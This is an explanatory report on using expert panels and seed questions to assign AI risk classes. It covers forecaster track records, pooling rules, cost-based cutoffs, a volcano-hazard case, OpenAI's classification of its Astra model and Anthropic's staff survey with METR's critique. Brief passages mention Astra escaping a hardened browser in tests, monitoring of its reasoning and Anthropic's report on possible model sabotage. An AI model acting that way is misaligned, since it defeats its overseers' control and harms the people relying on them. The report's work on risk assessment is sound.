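The Bayesian model is worth trying if the organiser has good reason to think experts share sources and has enough seeds to estimate each person's bias. It did not produce a stable answer for a panel with four experts and seven seeds. Averaging quantiles is defensible only for experts with a record of good calibration, and few of the panels in these studies would qualify.

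## Testing experts on a technology with little track record

Performance weights need ten or more seed questions that resemble the target questions, and these will be hard to find for AI. A panel on food poisoning can draw on decades of official statistics, but nobody has a record of past cases in which a novice tried to make a weapon with an AI model. The AI models that researchers have studied most carefully are also usually out of date. The reactor panels had an easier task in another way too. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that engineers can specify in advance how a nuclear plant might fail, which nobody can do for general-purpose AI systems.

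### Where seeds for AI can come from

The cleanest seed question is about an existing test result that the panel hasn't seen. An evaluator runs the test and seals the scores, the experts give their quantiles, and the organiser then compares the two. This checks whether experts know what current models can do and whether their confidence is justified. It doesn't check whether they can judge how a model's ability to answer questions translates into harm. Company staff who have seen the scores need other seed questions. The organiser should also ask the company for a batch of results and draw from it at random, since a company that picks the questions can influence who does well on them.

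Experts can be asked to predict the next model's score on a known benchmark, and the result arrives in weeks or months. This tests how well they judge the pace of progress, but someone can do well by extrapolating from past scores without knowing how the benchmark relates to danger.

Some scores also have little bearing on the target. METR (2025) ran a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how well people predict, involving 8 people experienced in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters. The experts' median estimate of the chance of a threefold speed-up in AI progress before 2029 was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%. Supposing that AI had beaten human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects raised the superforecasters' median to 18%. Beating humans on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, would have changed little, because many participants expected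 it anyway. An organiser can check a proposed seed in the same way. If no plausible answer would change anyone's estimate of the target, the seed is probably too remote from it.

A trial that is still running comes closer to the target because it measures what people manage to do with a model. But its recruits differ from real attackers, and such trials are rare and slow.

Seed questions about recorded incidents, such as fraud or break-ins, test whether experts know how often people attempt harm and how often they fail, which capability tests don't measure. But most of these incidents involved weaker AI or none, and the counts exclude undetected incidents. Experts answering from home can also look the numbers up, so these questions work better in a supervised room.

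Short-term forecasts cover anything else that will be known soon, such as a company's revenue next quarter. They test whether experts follow events and can put sensible probabilities on them. The METR pilot also included general-knowledge questions, which test skill with probabilities but not knowledge of AI.

### Three draft seeds

Suppose a panel has to judge whether a company's new model helps novices enough in biology to pass a threshold. The experts give 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for each of these:

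> 1. An outside evaluator asked the new model 400 unpublished laboratory troubleshooting questions, with its safeguards removed and one attempt at each. How many did the model answer correctly, according to the sealed results?
>
> 2. In a trial that ends on 29 January 2027, 150 novices have the company's previous model and eight weeks in a stocked laboratory. How many will keep a human cell culture alive for 14 days in a row, according to graders who do not know who had the model?
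>
> 3. In October 2026 the company drew 1,000 conversations at random from those its filters had blocked as possible biological misuse. Two reviewers judged each one by the same written rules. How many did both class as a real attempt to cause harm?

The second seed question covers a single step because so few novices finish every task, and Cooke's bins work poorly with small counts. The third is the only one about people who might want to do harm, but it leaves out those who got past the filters.

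Seven more seeds like these would not give the panel ten separate tests. Cooke's scoring assumes that the seeds are independent, but an expert who underestimates the pace of AI will guess too low on every question about scores. The organiser can reduce this problem by mixing seeds about models, novices and attackers. Using results from several companies helps less, because the same belief about the pace of AI would affect the expert's guesses about all of them.

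### How forecasters have done on AI

In 2022 the institute gathered 169 superforecasters and subject specialists for a tournament on threats to humanity. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, compared the forecasts with what happened. These are the probabilities that each group had given to the results AI went on to achieve:

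| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

One such miss proves little, since an event with a 2.3% chance should happen about one time in 43. Four misses in the same direction seem to come from a single wrong belief about the pace of AI. The forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, so general caution about technology doesn't explain the AI misses. The median expert expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

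Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups and the median of everyone's forecasts failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend. An organiser who uses next-model scores as seeds could therefore include a trend line, with an error band, and score it in the same way as an expert's forecasts. If hardly anyone beats it, the organiser can use the line for that kind of question and have the experts spend their time on others.

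Biologists made a similar mistake about the pace of AI. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the chance that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or 1.5% if an AI model had matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The superforecasters' answers were similar.

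Most of the panel did not expect a model to do this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

The panel's answers don't quite show that the risk was already five times its baseline, though they imply it if taken literally. The experts were imagining a world they thought was years away, and some may have assumed that a model that good at virology questions would be good at much else too. The score came earlier than they expected, and the laboratory trial that summer found no clear gain for novices.

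A later survey suggests that opinion moved less than the forecasts implied once the condition was met. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 forecasters while that trial was running, after o3 had matched the virologists. Their median forecast for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. The comparison is loose because the panel was different and the event was slightly broader, also counting $1 trillion in damage.

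The same survey shows that a running trial can help test a panel's accuracy. The virologists made the least accurate forecasts of how many novices would finish. Their median forecasts were 30% without AI help and 40% with it, compared with 8% and 16% for the superforecasters and actual results of 6.6% and 5.2%. With only 17 virologists, the gap could be partly due to chance. Parry and colleagues then ranked everyone on 12 questions whose answers were known. The top fifth included ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists.

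One-year forecasts of AI can be accurate on some measures and far off on others. Epoch AI analysed a survey of 421 people, mostly followers of the website AI Digest, who forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. Their forecasts were too low for Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, where they predicted 62% and the result was 82%. They were much too low for the combined revenue of three AI companies, predicting $16 billion a year when the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

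One of their questions was directly about a risk class. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high", and it did. Epoch AI thinks the error came mainly from underestimating how much models could help non-experts. This is an awkward seed question, however, because the answer was OpenAI's own classification. It tested how well people could predict both the company's decision and the danger of its models.

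The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public every month. In late 2025 its median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% just after the survey closed. According to a reader's comment, the model did so by solving five of 15 problems. A seed question that depends on so few problems is noisy, but the panel's forecast was still about five years too late.

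The panel's forecasts were closer in the spring of 2026 but still low. One question was about METR's time horizon, the length of software task, measured in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best figure was 1.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

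Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked the forecasts he had made as a LEAP panellist. He had forecast a best score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel, but the best score had reached 94% by September. He also cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. Todd says AI seems to have done so in September 2026. But he and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have had large effects on output or employment. Todd says his forecasts improved once he corrected two mistakes, one of which was expecting the faster progress since 2024 to slow down again. This is a reason to show experts their results on the seed questions before they finalise their answers to the target questions.

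### From next year's scores to rare events

Organisers hope that an expert who does well on seed questions will also do well on the question they cannot check. In the 2022 tournament, the institute looked for a link between accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and views on the large risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so nobody could use the short-run scores to decide whether the worried participants or the calm ones were more credible. This doesn't show that forecasting skill is useless for long-run risk, because the groups differed little in accuracy and there was little variation for the long-run views to correlate with.

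Forecasts can also be well calibrated overall but biased on the questions that matter most. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

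Risk panels mostly answer conditional questions, such as how likely an epidemic is if a model can do a certain thing. Skill may not carry over to conditional questions either. When the institute tested AI forecasters about a year ago, they did significantly worse on such questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Human forecasters may not have this problem, but ordinary seed questions would not reveal it if they did.

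Forecasts of rare events are also hard to test because each year without the event provides little evidence. Suppose one expert puts the chance of an AI-enabled epidemic at 1% a year and another puts it at 0.1%. A year without an epidemic favours the second expert by only 0.999 to 0.99, or about 1.009 to 1, so it would take roughly 250 such years to favour her by ten to one. A single epidemic would favour the first expert by ten to one, but it would come too late to help whoever had to classify the model. LEAP's experts give a 2% chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2050, and whatever happens by then will provide very little evidence about whether 2% was right.

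Using many rare events as seeds doesn't solve this problem. If an expert gives a 1% probability to each of 300 unrelated events, about three should happen, but there is still a 5% chance that none will. No organiser can ask 300 seed questions. With ten, there is a 90% chance that none of the events will happen, and then someone who called all ten impossible gets a better score than the expert who had the odds right. The institute says simple rules did so well in its tournament partly because many low-probability events did not occur. A seed set full of such events rewards people for expecting nothing to happen, so it is a poor way to choose a panel on catastrophic risk.

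The choice of seed questions can therefore favour one group before anyone answers a target question. Seeds about AI test scores from 2022 would have given more weight to the domain experts, and seeds from the laboratory trial would have given more to the superforecasters.

### Whether failing the seeds should still disqualify an expert

A supporter of Cooke's model can accept all this and reply that seed questions are meant to identify experts who should not be trusted. Someone whose 90% ranges miss six of ten known answers is overconfident, and there is no reason to expect her ranges to be better on a question that nobody can check. Failing the seed questions would therefore be a reason to distrust an expert's estimates about catastrophes, even if passing them might prove little. The random expert tests support this, since they distinguished the worst experts from chance more clearly than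 they did the best.

That is a good argument for removing individuals who do much worse than their colleagues, but it works less well when most of the panel makes the same mistake. A strict rule applied to the 2025 biorisk study would have dismissed most of the biologists for misjudging when a model would pass a virology test, though the organisers mainly needed them to judge what would follow if one did. An organiser can ask biologists to assume that a model has the capability, without asking when that will happen. Experts who fail seed questions about pace can then lose their weight on questions about pace but keep it on questions about laboratories and attackers, provided they pass seed questions on those.

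Removing forecasters who do poorly on seed questions may change the estimate only a little. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the median risk of a large outbreak in 2028 was 0.18% among the 15 best forecasters and 0.3% among all 77. The middle half of the full group's estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. After everyone had seen the trial's results, the medians were 0.10% for the best 15 and 0.2% for the 65 who answered again. Both times, selecting on seed questions lowered the median by much less than the forecasters disagreed. An organiser who removes people should publish the estimate with and without them, because if the two figures fall in different risk classes, the class depends on the choice of seed questions.

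## Turning the panel's probabilities into a risk class

A panel's estimate of the chance that a technology is over a threshold does not by itself determine the technology's risk class. A regulator given an estimate of 11% must also decide how high a chance is too high, which depends on how bad it would be to classify the technology too strictly or too leniently.

### From a distribution to classes

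Suppose a regulator classifies AI models by how many of 100 novices would finish a set of laboratory tasks with the model's help. Fewer than 20 means "below threshold", 20 to 49 means "high", and 50 or more means "critical". The panel's pooled distribution has a 5% quantile of 2, a median of 12 and a 95% quantile of 40. The probability of each class is the share of the distribution that falls within its boundaries.

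The analyst can spread the probability evenly within each bin, as Cooke's model does. The bin from 12 to 40 holds 45% of the probability. About 71% of that bin lies above 20, which contributes 32 percentage points to "high". The last 5% of the probability lies between 40 and 100, and a sixth of it falls below 50 and so also counts as "high". This gives 63% for "below threshold", 33% for "high" and 4% for "critical".

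"Below threshold" is the most probable class, but a report that gave only this class would omit the 37% chance that the model belongs in a higher one.

The 4% is fragile because it assumes that answers could go as high as 100. If the analyst ended the range at 60, the chance of "critical" would drop to 2.5%, even though no expert had changed an answer. Asking the panel directly for the chance of 50 or more would avoid this, but it would reveal the boundary and encourage experts to anchor on it. Asking for a 99% quantile as well is a reasonable compromise.

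### What each mistake costs

A regulator can overclassify a technology, which means imposing strict precautions on something that is below the threshold, or miss one that is over it. Let p be the probability that the technology is over the threshold. Measure both costs as the extra loss compared with choosing the right class. Moving up is a mistake with probability 1 − p and staying put is a mistake with probability p, so the expected costs are

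> moving up: (1 − p) × cost of overclassifying
>
> staying put: p × cost of missing

Moving up has the lower expected cost when

> p > cost of overclassifying / (cost of overclassifying + cost of missing)

If a miss is 19 times as costly as overclassifying, the cutoff is 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. Only the ratio matters:

| A miss costs this many times as much | Move up when p exceeds |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% |
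| 4 | 20% |
| 19 | 5% |
| 99 | 1% |
| 999 | 0.1% |

Each boundary needs its own cutoff, because a mistake at "critical" may do far more harm than one at "high". In the example, the model has a 37% chance of being "high" or worse and a 4% chance of being "critical", so a 5% cutoff at both boundaries classifies it as "high". With a 1% cutoff at the upper boundary, it would be "critical".

The rule assumes that the regulator has to choose now. More testing is worth most when p is close to the cutoff. With costs of 1 and 19 and a probability of 5%, either choice has an expected cost of 0.95, so a test that settled the question would be worth nearly as much as avoiding one overclassification. That holds only if it is safe to wait for the result.

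The rule also treats the precautions as a single package. If some of them would prevent the same harm at a tenth of the cost, their cutoff would be about 0.5%, so a regulator could apply them at a much lower probability than the full set.

### When the pooling method decides the class

Three experts put the chance that a model is over the threshold at 1%, 3% and 30%, and the cutoff is 5%. The mean is 11.3% and the median is 3%. A third option is the geometric mean of the odds, which is the cube root of 1/99 × 3/97 × 30/70. This gives odds of 0.051, which correspond to a probability of 4.9%.

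| Method | Pooled probability | Class at a 5% cutoff | Moves up if a miss is more than this many times as costly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 11.3% | higher | 7.8 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.9% | lower | 19.5 |
| Median | 3% | lower | 32.3 |

The last column shows how the choice of method affects the class. All three methods give the higher class if everyone agrees that a miss is 50 times as bad, and the lower class if everyone agrees on 5 times. Between those values the methods can give different classes, so someone who picks the method after seeing the answers is also picking the class.

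The mean suits a panel whose members hold rival theories, one of which may be right. It also fits the cost rule, because the action with the lowest expected cost under the mean is the one with the lowest cost averaged over the experts. The median limits the influence of an outlier, whether that answer is wild or well informed. The geometric mean of odds gives great influence to anyone who is nearly certain. If the first expert had said 0.01% instead of 1%, the mean would have barely moved, while the geometric mean of odds would have fallen from 4.9% to 1.1%. Few experts could defend the difference between 1% and 0.01% on a question like this, so the mean seems the safer default for risk classes, though evidence from questions with known answers favours pooling whole distributions where the panel has given them.

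Experts' estimates can differ widely, as they did in a dispute over war reparations. *Some Case Histories of Expert Elicitation* (Aspinall, 2013) describes a Harvard study that supported Kuwait's claim for deaths caused by the first Gulf War. Six experts gave best estimates of 13, 32, 54, 110, 164 and 2,874 deaths. Equal weights gave 82 deaths, with a 90% range of 18 to 400. Performance weights gave 35, with a range of 16 to 54. The choice of weights would have decided whether the estimate crossed a threshold of 50 deaths. The United Nations commission that judged the claim did not accept either figure, because it held that expert judgements were "not actual data".

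### What to publish beside the class

A class on its own throws away most of what the panel supplied. For the three experts, a useful record could be as short as this:

> We assign the higher risk class because the panel's mean probability that the model is over the threshold is 11%, above our 5% cutoff. The three experts answered 1%, 3% and 30%. We set the cutoff at 5% because we treat a miss as 19 times as bad as overclassifying. We chose the mean before anyone answered; the median, 3%, would have given the lower class. The expert who answered 30% had watched novices correct their technique by sending the model photos of their work, which the other two had not seen.

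The last two sentences may be more useful than the average. Someone can check whether the photos help, and the other two experts can say whether knowing about them would change their answers. If the outlier misread the question, the organiser can ask her again.

When experts estimate a quantity, the record should include the pooled distribution and each expert's quantiles, so that a reader who prefers a different class boundary can recalculate the class. Coarse answer options, like those in Anthropic's staff survey, can make that impossible.

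### Why a risk matrix can rank risks backwards

Many organisations use a risk matrix instead of the distribution. A risk matrix is a table that assigns a class to each combination of probability band and severity band. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows that such tables can assign the higher class to the smaller of two risks.

Take a matrix with two bands on each side. Probability is low below 50%, and damage is low below $50 million. A hazard is "low" if both are low, "high" if both are high, and "medium" otherwise. Three hazards go in:

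| Hazard | Probability | Damage | Expected loss | Class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 37% | $38 million | $14.1 million | Low |
| B | 60% | $15 million | $9.0 million | Medium |
| C | 10% | $65 million | $6.5 million | Medium |

Hazard A has the largest expected loss but the lowest class. In all three rows, the percentage and the number of millions add up to 75. Whenever they do, any hazard in the "low" cell has a larger expected loss than any in the "medium" cells, so an organisation that fixed the "medium" hazards first would do worse than one that chose at random. Risks often follow this kind of pattern, since frequent accidents tend to be small and disasters rare.

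Cox also found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Finer bands help with that, but not with uncertain inputs. According to *Prioritization of hazards for risk and resilience management*, full calculations for infrastructure can be uncertain by three orders of magnitude in either direction, which is one reason analysts turn to matrices. But a matrix doesn't reduce the uncertainty. A probability of 0.1% that could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 might belong in any row. The same paper criticises most matrix methods for forcing or inferring a consensus and ignoring how much participants disagreed.

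A risk matrix for engineered nanoparticles shows one way to score missing information. Laboratories were handling these particles before toxicologists knew how harmful most of them were, and in 2008 Samuel Paik, David Zalk and Paul Swuste published a pilot tool for choosing precautions. The user scores the material's likely severity and the probability of exposure, each out of 100. A four-by-four matrix then converts the two scores into one of four risk levels, with precautions ranging from general ventilation to calling in a specialist. An answer of "unknown" gets 75% of the points for the worst answer. If everything about a material is unknown, the tool recommends containment, the second-strictest level.

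The tool was applied to five operations at two American government laboratories. Four already had controls that met or exceeded its recommendation, and one needed an upgrade. The tool therefore roughly agreed with the laboratories' existing practice, but this doesn't show that either was right. The 75% is a policy on caution written into the scoring, and because it is visible, a critic can ask why it isn't 50% or 100%. But a material with known moderate hazards can get the same score as one with no data at all, whereas a panel's probability distribution would distinguish them.

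### Three decades on Montserrat

The longest-running use of elicitation for public safety decisions is on Montserrat, a small British island in the Caribbean. The idea came from a crisis on nearby Guadeloupe in 1976, when the authorities evacuated a large population for several months because of volcanic unrest that never led to a major eruption, and the scientists quarrelled in public. *Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment* (Aspinall, 2006) recounts how this led Aspinall and a colleague to propose Cooke's method for volcanic crises. Soon afterwards, in July 1995, Montserrat's Soufrière Hills volcano became active.

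The organisers drew up seed questions within weeks. One was what percentage of volcanic deaths worldwide were caused by pyroclastic flows, the avalanches of hot gas and ash that are the main danger on the island. Another was what a well-known evacuation had cost. Over the next decade more than 70 scientists and technical staff went through the scoring, including local technicians whose views, Aspinall thinks, a traditional hierarchy would have ignored.

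With the standard settings, the scores gave the best expert 48,000 times as much weight as the worst. The analysts could cut this ratio to 27 to 1 by weakening the statistical test, and Aspinall says stakeholders find the smaller spread easier to tolerate. Weakening the test also widened the pooled ranges, which he defends as a conservative picture of the scientists' uncertainty. But if analysts widen the distribution to be safe and officials then choose a low cutoff for the same reason, caution is counted twice and nobody can tell how cautious the final decision is.

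In June 1997 a pyroclastic flow killed 19 people inside the exclusion zone. A panel made the first comprehensive risk assessment that December, and a Scientific Advisory Committee took over in 2003, usually meeting every six months. Aspinall and Wadge (2015), in *Risk assessment case history*, explain that the committee typically considers 10 to 30 scenarios and estimates the probability of each over the next year. An assessment lapses if something significant happens in the meantime. In one case, the committee estimated a 34% probability, with a 90% range from 6% to 66%, that the next significant development within a year would be fresh lava, given conditions at the time.

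Analysts feed these distributions into a simulation that combines them with the number of people living in each area. The simulation gives the annual risk of death for a resident or worker, and the probability of any given number of deaths. Officials can then see how moving a boundary would change these risks. A 2001 analysis showed how much extending the exclusion zone further from the volcano would reduce the risk of mass casualties, and presented this alongside the island's risks from hurricanes and earthquakes.

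The committee has also checked 110 of its forecasts. It scored each one by squaring the gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), and compared the score with that of an uninformed baseline. The committee beat the baseline on 84 forecasts, including 61 of the 75 about life-threatening events. This is better evidence than most panels on rare dangers can offer, though the baseline is easy to beat and forecasts about one volcano are not independent. Aspinall thinks that some of the failures to beat the baseline reflect caution about the most dangerous scenarios.

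How officials used the probabilities is less clear. Aspinall and Wadge admit that few if any changes to the zones can be traced to specific advice, although most were consistent with it. The observatory's own staff recommended the day-to-day hazard level, and the authorities never formally told the committee why they had moved a boundary. Montserrat had no agreed level of tolerable risk and no cost-benefit rule for evacuations, and nobody wrote down a probability cutoff in the 17 years that the scientists supplied estimates.

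Such a rule is feasible. *Probabilistic eruption forecasting and the call for an evacuation* (2007) proposes one for Vesuvius that combines eruption probabilities with a cost-benefit analysis, so that others can test the reasoning behind an evacuation order. On St Vincent, another Caribbean island, scientists had to decide whether staff could safely visit monitoring stations during an eruption. *Responding to eruptive transitions during the 2020–2021 eruption of La Soufrière volcano* describes a procedure that sets a threshold of acceptable risk separately from estimating the eruption probabilities. Ideally the threshold is set before any unrest, but on St Vincent the eruption had already begun.

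In 2025 Montserrat's committee estimated a worker's annual risk of death in the most restricted zone at under 3 in a million and classed it as "minimal to negligible", according to Discover Montserrat's *Scientific Report Confirms Montserrat’s Volcano Remains in a State of Unrest* (2025). The committee chose that class by comparing the risk with those from hurricanes and earthquakes. In June 2026 the observatory's director gave a 15.6% chance of significant activity within a year, according to Discover Montserrat's *Volcano Still Active, But Creating New Opportunities for Montserrat, Says MVO Director* (2026). By November the unrest had declined further, and Discover Montserrat's *Soufrière Hills Volcano Continues to Show Declining Levels of Unrest, MVO Reports* (2026) reports only that explosions and pyroclastic flows are unlikely in the coming year.

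### OpenAI's precautionary classes

OpenAI classifies its own models under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas. The company dropped its "low" and "medium" levels in April 2025 because they had not affected its decisions. In biology, a model is High if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. The classification draws on both test results and "holistic judgment". An internal group of company leaders either decides whether a model has crossed a threshold or asks for deeper research. It then recommends safeguards, which OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects.

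When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it treated the reasoning version as High in biology. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes this as a precaution and says the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026, OpenAI also treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity because, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, it could not rule out that the model had reached that level.

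On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in a forthcoming model, Astra. In cybersecurity, Critical means roughly that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks from a general instruction. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model's reasoning during training and testing.

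On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra met the threshold. The model had scored 100% on a public test of writing exploits, but OpenAI suspected that the answers had leaked into the training data, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. In work led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and took control of a hardened operating system. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release with added safeguards.

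The precaution was confirmed as right within 25 days because anyone can watch a working exploit run. Biology has no equally quick way to show what novices would manage with help, so a panel would be more useful there.

"Cannot rule out" is a weak basis for a class, because it could mean a probability of 1% or 40%. Taken literally, it covers any probability above zero, which would put nearly every new model in the top class. OpenAI must have used some higher cutoff, but its August and September announcements about Astra don't give a probability, a cutoff or a cost ratio. An outsider therefore can't tell whether the company would make the same decision again on the same evidence. Montserrat's committee published its probabilities, but it didn't give a cutoff either.

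### Who sets the costs

The cost ratio is partly a matter of fact. Missing a dangerous model doesn't cause a disaster by itself, so the cost of a miss is the size of the harm multiplied by the amount the miss raises its probability. Suppose overclassifying a model would cost $500 million in delays and lost use, and the harm to prevent is $200 billion. If a miss would raise the chance of that harm by 5 percentage points, it costs $10 billion, and the cutoff is just under 5%. If it would raise the chance by half a point, it costs $1 billion, and the cutoff is 33%. A panel can help to estimate how much a miss would raise the chance of harm.

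Expert elicitation cannot determine how much delay to software is worth accepting to save a life, or whether a death from an attack should count for more than a death from a treatment that came too late. Those are choices about values, and people who agree on every probability may still disagree about them. Aspinall and Wadge describe a tension on Montserrat between individuals who accept a higher risk, for instance to stay near their homes, and a society that wants to avoid casualties. Better forecasts of the volcano would not resolve this tension.

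It also matters who is harmed by each kind of mistake. When OpenAI overclassifies a model, it loses sales, and its customers, including people who defend computer systems, have requests blocked. When it underclassifies one, most of the harm falls on people who had no part in the decision. OpenAI set its own threshold for "severe harm" at thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also reserves the right to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones, provided that this doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk and that it announces the change. A panel could estimate whether the overall risk would rise, but deciding how much of a rise is "meaningful" requires a judgment about how much risk is acceptable.

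Even if a decision-maker never states how much worse a miss is than overclassifying, their decisions imply a limit on that ratio. Leaving a technology in the lower class when it has an 11% probability of belonging in the higher one makes sense only if a miss is less than about eight times as bad as overclassifying. Anyone who has the panel's published probability can calculate this limit and ask the decision-maker to defend it.

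## How AI companies use staff surveys to judge risk thresholds

A working exploit quickly shows that an AI model can hack software, but no equally quick test can show whether a model could do a researcher's job, because the job lasts for months and much of it is deciding what to do next. Researchers who use the model every day can judge this best, and most of them work for the company that made it. Early in 2026, Anthropic surveyed 16 of its staff and used their answers as its main evidence that a model was below a risk threshold.

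### From research tasks to a survey of 16

Anthropic worries about models that speed up AI research because progress could advance faster than its methods of assessing and limiting risk. Its old policy had a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model would cross if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". The company would then have had to argue in writing that it had found and reduced the risks of the model pursuing its own goals.

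Anthropic used to rule out the threshold with a set of research tasks, reasoning that a model that failed them could hardly replace a researcher. One task is to make a piece of low-level code run faster, and Anthropic estimates that a 300-fold speed-up would take an expert about 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speed-up with experimental supporting software and 190-fold with the usual set-up. On scaled-down versions of the company's own research projects, it scored 0.612, and only a score below 0.6 would have ruled out the threshold.

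Opus 4.6 still failed a few tests. The compiler it wrote for an unfamiliar programming language passed 66% of the hard cases, below the pass mark of 90%. It also fixed an average of 21.24 out of 45 difficult software bugs, below the mark of 22.5 for an earlier and lower threshold. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes most of the automated tests as saturated and no longer useful for ruling anything out.

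The decision then rested mainly on the survey. Anthropic asked the 16 whether there was a more than 50% chance that supporting software and tools built within three months could turn the model into a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher. Earlier surveys had concentrated on the staff who used the models most. This time the company included people from general research and infrastructure, because heavy users may do work that is unusually easy to automate. However, people who use a model less also know less about what it can do.

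Eleven of the 16 said the model was unlikely to become a replacement for a researcher within three months. Three said it was likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic contacted these five directly. Some of their answers looked inconsistent, since a person who thinks a model can replace a researcher should not also doubt that it can handle a week-long task with human help. Anthropic reported that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or became more pessimistic about the model when they reconsidered. It published the result that none of the 16 believed the model could become a replacement.

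The staff also estimated how much the model raised their own productivity. The answers ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, a doubling. A few very high answers pulled the mean up to 152%. Respondents said the model had enough "raw power" for the job but lacked taste, lost track of large codebases and struggled to revise a plan when it learned something new. Some had seen it finish a week's work in under a day with some help.

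Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but called the case for this conclusion "more tenuous than for any previous model". As a precaution, it prepared a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work, which is roughly what it would have had to do if the model had crossed the threshold.

If all 16 respondents had put the chance at 40%, the result would still have been that nobody expected a replacement, because the question used a 50% cutoff. Under the cost rule, that cutoff makes sense only if missing a dangerous model is no worse than overclassifying a harmless one. This is hard to believe of a threshold that Anthropic set to catch a possible loss of control over AI progress.

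The answers also leave the panel's average probability almost unknown. Suppose "already possible" means 100%, "likely" means 50% to 100%, and "unlikely" means 0% to 50%. The average of the first 16 answers could then be anywhere from 22% to 66%.

### METR's objections

In March 2026 METR began an outside review of the part of Anthropic's February *Risk Report* that relied on this survey. Anthropic gave METR the list of questions and summaries of the conversations with the five employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, graded each objection as minor, significant or critical. It found no critical problems, meaning ones that would probably change the conclusion.

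METR rated the survey's coarse answer options as a significant problem. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought a replacement almost impossible had to tick the same box as someone who put the chance at 49%. METR suggested adding an option such as "below 1%" or letting people write any percentage.

The survey's wording was a minor problem. Anthropic had called the survey the "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and told respondents at the start that it was one of the main inputs to the decision. The crucial question was in a table headed as capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", so employees who read the heading knew the expected answer before giving their own.

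METR also rated the follow-up conversations as a minor problem. People may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a form, though nothing in the summaries suggested that anyone pressed the five hard. But even a friendly follow-up would have been one-sided. If four of 16 people really think a replacement is likely, and a quarter of each camp misreads the question and gives the wrong answer, then three of the four say "likely", and so do three of the other 12. If the organiser talks only to these six, the three mistaken ones change their answers and the count falls to three. If the organiser talks to everyone, the count is four, because the fourth believer also gets to correct a mistake. When a threshold depends on how many people raise the alarm, this problem seems more serious than METR rated it.

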